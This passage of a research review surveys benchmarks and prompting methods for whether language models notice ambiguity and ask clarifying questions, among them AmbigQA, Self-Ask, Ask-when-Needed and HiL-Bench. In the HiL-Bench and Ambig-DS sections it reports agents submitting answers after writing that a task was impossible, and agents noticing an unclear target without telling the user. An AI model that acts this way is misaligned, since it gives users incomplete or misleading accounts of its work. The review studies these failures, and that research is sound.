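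Some of the apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. Tang and colleagues checked AmbigQA questions by hand and found some labelled ambiguous that have only one answer as worded. For example, the dataset gives "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" an alternative reading that asks about the first woman to do so. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "Where is the Colosseum?" is clear by this standard, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. So are 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous.

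Even so, label errors would have to be very common to explain the low scores entirely. A perfect judge would score 62% only if 38% of the labels were wrong, averaged over the two classes.

Another test avoids bias toward one verdict. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, asked three open models whether a question was ambiguous and used the probability of a "yes" as the question's score. They measured how often an ambiguous question scored higher than a clear one, where 0.5 is chance. On 500 AmbigQA questions, each with a Wikipedia passage, the models got between 0.50 and 0.55, and the largest, Gemma-3-27B, did worst. All three are much smaller than frontier models, so the result is weak evidence of what those can do.

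A model's internal activations may also contain more information about ambiguity than its stated judgement reflects. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the classifiers scored 0.71 to 0.73 at predicting AmbigQA's labels, while measures of the model's uncertainty in its answers scored only about 0.54. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they may have picked up features of the questions that the model itself doesn't use to judge ambiguity.

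### Ambiguity relative to the model

All the tests described so far give a question the same label for every model. Tang and colleagues instead base the label on *M*, the set of correct answers that a particular model can produce. They ask the model each rewrite of an ambiguous question ten times and count an answer as available if at least nine replies match it. A model with no available answer should abstain, a model with one should answer, and a model with two or more should ask for clarification. Larger models had more available answers, but even the strongest had far fewer than the dataset lists.

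Under this rule, one model can be right to ask a clarifying question while another is right to answer the same question directly. Scoring against a fixed label would count the direct answer as a failure, which could happen often with weaker models. In Su and Cardie's data, each ambiguous question has an average of 4.3 rewrites. Without passages, GPT-4.1 answered about 2.4 of them correctly and Qwen2.5-14B only 1.2, so under the model-relative rule Qwen2.5-14B would often have had no reason to ask.

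Lee and colleagues object that such a definition ties the label to one model's abilities, so the label may change with the next update. This is a good objection if the label is supposed to describe the request, because someone who means the 1967 film still needs an answer about it even if the model has never heard of it. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their sets leave out readings that a model recognises but can't answer. It would be better to record both whether the user's meaning is open and which of the possible meanings the model could deal with. This would distinguish a model that answers when it should have asked from one that lacked the other answer.

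In practice, a model has no list of rewrites to check itself against. Tang and colleagues therefore have it list possible answers six times, write a clarified question for each answer, and answer that question ten times. An answer is kept if it appears in at least six of the ten replies. Counting the kept answers was the best method overall for predicting which questions were ambiguous for a given model. Most of the earlier methods in the comparison, which included INTENT-SIM, did little better than chance. Describing the three-way rule in a prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to clarify, answer or abstain.

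### Newer models

The same paper partly tests whether newer models still treat clear questions as ambiguous. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to list every plausible answer to 100 clear questions, its list was exactly right 84% of the time, compared with 48% for the small model Qwen3-4B. On a hand-corrected set of ambiguous questions, GPT-5.5's list contained on average 69% of the answers it was able to give, and other answers made up about a fifth of the list on average.

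Models can score well more easily when they are told that a problem is ambiguous. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business problem, gave the models a list of possible types, and required them to name exactly three. Of the types each model named, 88% were correct for GPT-5.1 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test can't show whether either model would report ambiguities in a clear problem, because every problem contained three.

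The most careful test of recent models, *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026), had two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and the older Haiku 4.5) and two GPT-6 models (Luna and Sol) turn plain-language requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A user might ask for "the average rental price per day" of two films, one costing $6 for two days and the other $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. Both are reasonable, and a user who sees only the number won't know which calculation produced it.

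For each such choice, Xu and colleagues wrote three requests that are identical except that one asks for the first calculation, one asks for the second, and one leaves the choice open. This allows a better comparison than AmbigQA, whose ambiguous and clear questions are about different subjects and may differ in difficulty. They prompted the models to state any assumptions they made about what the request left open and to supply queries for other interpretations.

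Across 204 sets of requests, the models pointed out the choice a request left open 38% to 70% of the time. They almost never raised it when the wording settled the choice. Where a model could do both calculations, it gave both results for the ambiguous request in only 15% to 58% of sets. When it left one out, it could usually do that calculation correctly if asked for it alone.

The older models did nearly the opposite on AmbigQA, flagging many clear questions. The newer models seem more selective, but the change may be due as much to the task as to the models, because the specific requests state the calculation in full and few trivia questions are that explicit.

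Xu and colleagues describe most of the omissions as failures to report, because the models could compute the missing result when asked. But a model that can do a calculation on request may not notice that a vaguer request also allows for it. The test therefore can't show whether a model that returns only $2.00 considered the alternative and left it out, or never considered it.

Recent models still tend to answer first when given no instruction about ambiguity. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, which tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA questions with a simulated user who could reply.

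### What the user's reply would change

Labelling a question "ambiguous" or "underspecified" doesn't show how much asking would improve the answer. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much this improvement can vary. It introduces two sets of health questions that leave out information about the patient, and an agent that asks for that information before passing the question to one of five models. On the first set, where the models had to name a diagnosis, their first choice was exactly right at most 11% of the time without the extra information and 58% to 71% of the time with it.

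The second set asked whether a food was safe for the patient. GPT-5.5 was right 88.3% of the time without asking and 89.3% of the time with answers to its clarifying questions. More usefully, the answers reduced the number of unsafe foods it called safe from 22 to 14. A judgment test would treat both sets alike, because all the questions lack information about the patient.

A reply also helps only if the model can use it. The AmbigQA rewrites, which restate each question with the user's meaning filled in, give a rough estimate of how often it could. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4.1 answered 55% of the rewrites correctly, and 59% when given passages. It would therefore still have answered wrongly for about two in five of the possible meanings, even after learning exactly what the user meant. Real replies may be harder to use than rewrites, because a user is more likely to type "the old one"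 than a full question, and the model then has to work out which film that is and connect it to the earlier question.

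## Prompting experiments with Self-Ask and Ask-when-Needed

Self-Ask and Ask-when-Needed are prompting methods that get a language model to write questions before it answers or acts. Both change only the text the model reads, not its weights, so their effect disappears when the prompt is removed, unlike the effect of training a model to ask. People often describe them as training methods anyway, and the field's vocabulary makes this mistake easy. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) called their paper on Ask-when-Needed *Learning to Ask*. Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) write in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* that examples in a prompt can "train" a model, though they add that its parameters stay the same.

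Another difference is that Self-Ask has the model put sub-questions to itself or to a search engine, while Ask-when-Needed has it question the user. Fu and Du (2025) point out in *First Ask Then Answer* that self-questioning draws only on what the model has learned or can retrieve. If an employee hasn't said how long a meeting will last, the office assistant can't find out by asking itself.

### Self-Ask and the compositionality gap

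Press and colleagues introduced Self-Ask in 2022 for questions that require a model to combine facts. One of their examples is "Who was president of the U.S. when superconductivity was discovered?" The model needs the year of the discovery, 1911, and then the president in that year, William Howard Taft. It may answer each of these smaller questions correctly and still get the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which this happens, out of all those where the model gets both steps right:

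gap = 1 − P(combined answer right | both steps right)

If a model can correctly state both facts for 100 combined questions but answers only 60 of those questions correctly, its gap is 40%. Questions for which it can't state both facts don't count.

A Self-Ask prompt begins with a few worked examples, each of which breaks a question into follow-up questions. When the model then reads the question about superconductivity, it continues in the same format:

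1. It writes that the question needs follow-up questions.
2. It asks for the year of the discovery and answers 1911.
3. It asks who was president in 1911 and answers William Howard Taft.
4. It gives Taft as the final answer.

In another version, a program sends each follow-up question to a search engine and inserts the result in place of the model's own answer.

Self-Ask is usually compared with step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps without phrasing them as questions. According to Plaat and colleagues, Self-Ask scored a few percentage points higher on three sets of multi-step questions. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-3's score on school mathematics problems from 15.6% to 46.9%. The tasks differ, but judging by these figures, most of the benefit seems to come from writing the steps down, and only a little from turning them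 into questions.

### Whether the gap persists

Larger versions of GPT-3 knew more single facts, but their ability to combine them didn't keep up, so the gap did not shrink. Later models do better. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on 100 examples of each of four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located or the birth year of a book's author.

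| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap by less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The prompts called for only the answer, so the ordinary models had to combine the facts without writing anything down. The reasoning models could first write up to 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), which gave them much the same opportunity as Self-Ask. GPT-4o and o4-mini may differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain all of the drop in the gap from GPT-4o to o4-mini.

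Some newer models can combine facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini's score fell to 34% with three steps, and every model was at or near chance with four. For the two higher two-step scores, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more room to compute. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions. Some of the errors may come from facts the model didn't know, so these figures are not gaps in the strict sense.

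Small models still show the original problem of failing to combine facts they know. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each knew nearly all the individual facts in 20 two-step chains but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They often gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

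How a model learned its facts also affects whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that could not combine two invented facts learned in extra training, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier work that this ability depends on how training presents the knowledge.

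The gap now mainly affects models that answer without written steps, and a model that reasons in writing needs Self-Ask less. But the gap remains a problem for self-assessment, because a model that checks only whether it has each fact would find nothing missing and could still answer incorrectly.

### What a better final answer leaves open

A better final answer with Self-Ask doesn't show that the model knows what it lacks, even though the model writes out what it needs to find. Each example in the prompt breaks a question down, so the model may write follow-up questions just to continue the pattern. In the cases that make up the compositionality gap, the model also already knows both facts it needs. Writing them down helps the model combine them, but it had no missing fact to notice.

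Adding a search engine makes the results even harder to interpret, since it may supply a fact that the model lacked. The program sends every follow-up question to the engine, whether or not the model could have answered it. To show that the model monitors its own knowledge, an experiment would have to let it choose when to search, and compare how often it searches for facts it has and facts it lacks.

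A right final answer also doesn't show that the model could answer each step. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Gemma-3-27B two documents that together contained the answer to a question, then tested it on each step separately. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, the model failed only the first step in 33% of the cases where it got the whole question right. When everything was in English, the figure was 7%. The model still drew on the first document in these cases, so it was not just guessing, but it reached the answer without having to state the intermediate fact.

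Conversely, they found that the model had answered both steps correctly in up to 18% of the questions it got wrong. Giving it the sub-questions one at a time raised its average score on those failures from 7.16 to 39.77 out of 100, measured by word overlap with the right answer. But the researchers supplied the sub-questions, so the model improved without having to work out what to ask.

### How Ask-when-Needed works

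Ask-when-Needed is meant for agents. To see how instructions to agents go wrong, Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers write a total of 1,000 instructions for 100 tools, then sorted the faulty ones into four kinds.

| Fault | Share of faulty instructions | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | 56.0% | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | Ask for the missing detail |
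| Multiple references | 11.3% | A request for the director of "The Matrix", which has several versions | Ask which one the user means |
| Errors | 17.3% | A request to log in with a mistyped password | Ask for the correct information |
| Beyond the tools' capabilities | 15.3% | A request that none of the available tools can carry out | Say so and make no call |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 150 faulty instructions, which would be 15% of those the volunteers wrote. The volunteers knew which tool each instruction was for, so ordinary users may leave out more information.

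With this method, the model compares the instruction with the tool's documentation before each tool call. If it judges the instruction incomplete or incorrect, it asks the user and makes no call until it has everything it needs. The prompt tells the model to ask about missing details and apparent errors, gives it a set sentence to use when the tools can't do what the user wants, and includes worked examples of the different faults. For the office assistant, this check would reveal that the booking tool requires a length, but checking against a fixed list of arguments can't reveal every kind of problem with a request.

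Wang and colleagues tested the method on their benchmark, NoisyToolBench. They took 200 clear instructions from an existing collection, ToolBench, and added a fault to each. For each instruction they also wrote the question the model should ask, the user's answer and the tool calls that should follow. The published scores differ by multiples of two percentage points, which implies 50 instructions for each kind of fault.

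They used five measures:

- whether the model asks the expected question at any point
- whether it makes all the right tool calls with the right arguments
- whether its final response does what the user wanted
- how many irrelevant or repeated questions it asks
- how many steps it takes in total, counting reasoning, questions and tool calls.

A program called ToolEvaluator simulates the user and grades the model. When the model asks a question, ToolEvaluator calculates how similar it is in meaning to the expected one. If the similarity is above a threshold, ToolEvaluator replies with the prepared answer. Otherwise it replies that it can't provide more information and counts the question as irrelevant. GPT-4o judges the tool calls and the final response.

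### More questions, and a smaller gain in results

Wang and colleagues tested eight models with and without the added check. The table shows the results with step-by-step prompting for instructions that were missing information.

| Model | Asked the right question, before and after | Made the correct calls, before and after | Gave a right final response, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
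| GPT-4 | 74% → 94% | 48% → 62% | 32% → 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% | 16% → 34% |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% | 16% → 52% |

The check had a large effect on asking. With it, GPT-4o's rate of asking the right question rose by 38 percentage points, but its rate of correct calls rose by only 10 points and its rate of correct final responses by 2, which is one instruction out of 50. GPT-4o obtained the missing detail in most cases but still often failed to use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the right question much less often than GPT-4o but gave more correct final responses.

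The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had asked almost no questions before. Their jump suggests that they could find many of the gaps once they were prompted to look for them and allowed to ask. The prompt changed at least the models' metacognitive control. It may also have changed their monitoring, by making them compare the instruction with the documentation, but the scores can't separate the two effects.

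Without the check, o3-mini never asked the right question but made the correct calls for 16% of these instructions. The paper attributes this to the model's reasoning ability. Perhaps the missing detail was easy to guess in those cases, so the question was hardly needed, or perhaps the grading was too lenient.

Ask-when-Needed did not always help. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's rate of correct calls on instructions with multiple references fell from 52% to 44% after the check was added. On instructions with errors, the rate at which it asked the right question fell from 52% to 48%. These drops amount to four instructions and two, too few to show that the method did harm, and another measure improved for each type of instruction. On instructions with errors, for example, correct calls rose from 26% to 34%.

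Some of the improvement may have come from delaying the tool call. Wang and colleagues also tested the models with a search method that lets a model abandon one course of action and try another. When information was missing, GPT-4 with this method asked the right question slightly less often with the check than without it (80% against 82%), but its correct calls rose from 16% to 56%. A question counts as right even if the model asks it after making a wrong call. The new prompt tells the model not to make any call until it has the information, which would explain why its calls improved even though it didn't ask the right question more often.

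Most models rarely asked needless questions. GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting asked at most 0.36 irrelevant or repeated questions per instruction across the four faults, but Gemini 1.5 Flash with the search method asked 5.34 when information was missing. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues criticise prompting strategies for lacking a principled way to decide which questions to ask and when to stop. Calculating the value of information is one such way.

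### How far to trust the scores

NoisyToolBench's main weakness is that it contains no clear requests. Every instruction calls for a question or a refusal, so a model that questioned everything would lose no points on the first measure. Counting irrelevant questions partly addresses this, but the count covers only conversations in which the model had a reason to ask something.

The prompt also lists the faults to look for, so the experiment tests how well models follow a checklist and gives little evidence of whether they notice problems unprompted. For requests beyond the tools' capabilities, GPT-4o's score rose from 10% to 92%, but the prompt had given it the exact sentence to write in such cases. Some of the increase may have come from wording that was easier for the evaluator to match.

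Matching questions by similarity can reject good questions and reward vague ones. A sensible question in unusual words may fall below the threshold, in which case the simulated user refuses to help and the model will probably fail the task. A vague question that resembles the expected one gets the full prepared answer, which a real user might not think to give. The scores therefore depend on how closely a model's wording matches the annotators' wording.

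Human annotators checked ToolEvaluator on 50 randomly chosen cases, and it was right in 90% of them. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. ToolEvaluator's errors could explain GPT-4o's rise in correct calls from 24 to 29, but o3-mini's rise in right questions, from none to 39 of 50, is far too large for them to explain. In a small study, five of the original volunteers gave the method's questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for relevance and helpfulness.

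### Clear requests

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the check hurts performance when instructions are already clear. On 200 clear instructions from ToolBench, GPT-4o's score fell slightly, from 54% to 51%. DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 64%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 60% to 64% and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 36% to 40%. On 200 clear requests from another benchmark, ShortcutsBench, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the right tool rose from 86% to 92.5%, but its rate of calling the tool correctly fell slightly, from 45% to 42.5%.

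These results support the claim that the check does little harm to accuracy. They don't include the number of needless questions, so a model could have interrupted the user on many clear requests and still scored well. GPT-4o, which had only a small gain, gave a correct final response to only about half of the clear instructions, so missing information was not its only difficulty.

A better design mixes clear and unclear requests. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, makes half of its tasks underspecified and scores whether the agent can tell which ones.

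*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compared prompts for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on a mix of ambiguous and clear questions about financial tables. When the prompt let the model choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. When the prompt forced it to ask a clarifying question every time, its answers scored an average of 0.18 on word overlap, compared with 0.31 when it answered immediately.

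One exchange suggests why asking can fail to help. The simulated user wanted the amount of a company's "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covered two years. The prompted model asked for "more context" when it needed to ask which year the user meant. The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure.

### Stronger models with permissive and cautious prompts

Results from a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the best models. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested five stronger models on data-science tasks, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. In one set of 51 tasks, the target to predict was ambiguous. For a task about bicycle rentals, they renamed the column of rental counts "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and told the agent to "predict value". In the other set, of 61 tasks, they removed the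 description of how predictions would be scored. The agent could ask one question before it started building a model, and a second language model answered truthfully.

The prompt strongly affected how often agents asked. A permissive prompt produced many questions on ambiguous tasks but also many on clear ones. Most of the needless questions had little to do with the task. In the first set, 88% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 were about style. With a conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous tasks in the first set and none of the clear ones. On the second set, some models almost never asked when given the same kind of prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on 5% of the ambiguous tasks, and GPT-5.4 on none.

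Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no prompt they tried could replace reliable detection of ambiguity. Their results fit this, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's success shows that a prompt can be enough when the problem is visible, as when two columns have interchangeable names. A missing scoring rule is harder to notice because nothing in the request indicates that it is missing. Huang and colleagues describe this difficulty with underspecified requests.

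The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. When the agents could not ask, Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the unclear target in 64% of its runs on the first set, but never told the user in its final answer that the choice could be corrected. On the second set, the five models' reasoning almost never mentioned the missing scoring rule. An instruction to ask could help when a model has noticed the problem but carries on anyway, and is less likely to help when the model shows little sign of having noticed it.

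GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.32 without a clear target, and rose back to 0.52 when it could ask questions. Without the scoring rule, its score fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the chance to ask restored it fully. Asking about the scoring rule therefore helped less, and an assistant that had to weigh the question against a user's time might reasonably skip it. But asking carried no penalty in this test, so an agent that had noticed the gap had no reason not to ask.

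## Interactive tests with simulated users

The agents in *Ambig-DS* could ask only one question, and only before they started building a model. In longer tasks, an agent may need more information partway through, possibly more than once. Interactive tests let a language model ask questions as it works and get answers, usually from a simulated user.

A test with a simulated user can score whether a model asks before it guesses, whether its question targets the missing detail, and whether it uses the reply correctly. This shows more than checking whether the model agrees with a label such as "ambiguous".

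### How HiL-Bench works

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 300 tasks that nobody can complete without asking. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent changes the code of a real software project, and half from BIRD, where it turns a plain-language question into a database query. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

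About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names southern ones.

Each gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, have one exact answer, and be impossible to guess or find by searching. It also had to be independent of the other gaps, have an answer that appeared nowhere in the task's files, and fit the task's context. A missing retry count would not qualify, because an experienced programmer would guess three. As a check, the team kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model came close to 90% when given all the answers.

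An agent can notice most gaps only by working on the task. It may have to open a database to discover that seven columns have similar names and that nothing shows which one holds the "overall" rating. Elfeki and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it could explore the databases. A test that gave the model only the request would therefore have missed most of the gaps the model could notice.

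The agent asks through a tool called ask_human. According to Scale Labs' score page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve itself. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays that person. It compares each question with sample questions for each gap and returns the stored answer if one matches. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

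### Ask-F1

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so HiL-Bench also scores how many of its questions were relevant:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%:

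2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.145

The agent scores 14.5%, although the ordinary average of 8% and 80% is 44%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, whatever the task. An agent with 40% recall and 80% precision gets the same score as one with the figures reversed, but the first leaves more gaps unfilled and will probably fail more tasks. Unlike the value of information, Ask-F1 also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do.

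### The first results

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models in April 2026. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Database: GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
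| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Coding: GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| Coding: GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| Coding: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
| Coding: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

With full information, the models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 64% to 88% of the coding tasks. When they had to decide when to ask, the best pass rates were 38% on the database tasks and 12% on the coding tasks. The models could do most of this work, so the drop comes mainly from information they failed to obtain.

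Pass rates understate how well the better models ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62% of the gaps in database tasks. If it had a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 15% of attempts (0.62⁴), and in at least one of three attempts 38% of the time. Its actual score was also 38%, though the exact match is partly luck, since some gaps are harder than others. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4-Pro a pass rate of less than 1%, but it passed 17%, perhaps because the gaps it found were concentrated in a few tasks.

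On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but the highest pass rate, an exception to the tight link Elfeki and colleagues describe between asking well and passing. It asked 4.7 questions per task, more than any other model, and most were off target. Irrelevant questions lower Ask-F1 but don't cause an agent to fail.

All four models also found gaps less reliably in code than the best two did in databases. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know many common programming patterns and fill a gap with the usual choice, whereas a business term that the database doesn't define is easier to recognise as a gap.

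### How the model families failed

To find out what went wrong, Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by type of error.

The GPT models seldom asked questions, averaging between 1.0 and 1.8 on tasks with nearly four gaps. They failed mostly by reasoning from a false belief. In one database task, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist. Access to ask_human hardly changed this pattern, because a model has no reason to ask about a column it already treats as correct.

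Claude Opus 4.6 explored for much longer and sometimes wrote that a task was impossible, but then submitted an answer anyway. This looks like monitoring without enough control. The paper reports this behavior in nine of the model's 20 "alignment" failures on database tasks (45%), which is too few cases to estimate reliably how often it happens.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 per task, and fewer than half were relevant. When it couldn't ask, it often studied a database without running the query that mattered, which accounted for 28 of its 50 failures in using tools. When it could ask through ask_human, this accounted for 3 of 17 such failures. On coding tasks, being able to ask brought no comparable improvement.

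Elfeki and colleagues conclude that each family has a stable way of failing. This conclusion warrants some caution because the sorting model's reported agreement score of 0.93 measures its consistency with itself, and people only spot-checked its decisions.

Results also depend on the program that runs the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 3%. These products have their own tools for asking, but some discourage questions once coding has started. When the team added the ask_human tool and detailed guidance on asking, Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%.

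The two products also responded best to different instructions. Telling the agents that they must ask or fail the task raised Codex's average from 0.5 questions to 4.7, but Claude Code's by only 0.9. Claude Code gained more from a rule against inferring answers from existing code. Instructions can therefore reduce the reluctance to ask that GPT models showed in the first tests, at least by the time of GPT-5.5.

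### Scores of later models

Newer models do far better. These are some of the combined scores for coding and database tasks that Scale Labs listed in December 2026:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% |
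| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3% |

Scores from different months may not be strictly comparable. Older commentary on the same page gives Claude Opus 4.6 a combined score of 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has risen from about 20% to 35%, with no explanation for either change. The two older GPT models' scores have barely changed, so the test has probably not become easier for every model. A rise from 38% to nearly 80% is too large for such changes alone to explain.

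Even the best models do worse when they have to ask. Scale Labs also reports that Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark with complete instructions, but 57% of those in HiL-Bench. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the surrounding software differ, but it's unlikely that a model this good at coding fails mainly because the code is too hard.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Elfeki and colleagues improved a smaller model's questions by training it on tasks of this kind. Other developers may have done the same, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public. A model trained this way could learn to recognise missing information in general, or it could learn that tasks in this style always have gaps.

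### Choosing the next question

HiL-Bench accepts its questions in any order, so it reveals little about how well a model chooses among them. *QuestBench* isolates that choice. Each problem lacks exactly one necessary fact, and the model picks the question that would supply it from several options. Models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems, even when they could solve the complete version. The test can't show whether a model would notice the gap unaided, because the list of questions signals that a fact is missing.

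MT-InfoSeek, the test that Huang and colleagues built on their definition of underspecification, extends this to problems that lack several facts. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. When a test scores only the final answer, a model can score well by guessing. On MediQ, an earlier medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters gave the right answer in 60% to 70% of cases from the incomplete description alone. MT-InfoSeek therefore pairs the same opening information with different correct answers, so a model that always gives the most likely answer will often be wrong.

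Models usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much, especially when many facts were hidden. When they needed two or more facts, they rarely picked the exact set, even when told how many they needed. They did better asking a few questions at a time and reading the replies than asking the same number all at once. A poor first question did little harm if the second one found a needed fact.

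In the medical problems, the right question depends on the previous reply. If a patient's arm hurts most in the hand, the doctor should next ask whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If the forearm hurts most, the doctor should ask about redness. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually collected every fact. The order may have confused them, or they may have ordered their questions badly on the problems they understood least.

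Huang and colleagues also gave different models identical transcripts of a game of twenty questions. The models differed in how often they identified the object, so some failed to use information in the transcripts.

### Users who do not cooperate

The simulated users in these tests give short, true answers. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models cope with less helpful people. It has 85 requests for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity and continues each request with six types of user, for a total of 6,120 conversations. One type answers precisely, while the other five are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves, state something false or refuse to answer.

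At each turn, the model either asks a question or answers, and Luo and colleagues compare its choice with a reference. Under the reference, the model should answer after the simulated user replies precisely or refuses, and should usually keep asking after the other four types of reply. Most of the ten models tended to answer too early, and performance got worse as the conversations grew longer.

The conversations are already written, so the test measures timing but can't show whether a model's own question would have drawn a better reply. The rule for refusals is also too simple. If a user won't say which medicines they take, the model can still recommend a film without harm, but recommending a dose could be harmful. If asked for a dose, the model could abstain or explain how the answer depends on the user's other medicines.

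### Asking during a long search

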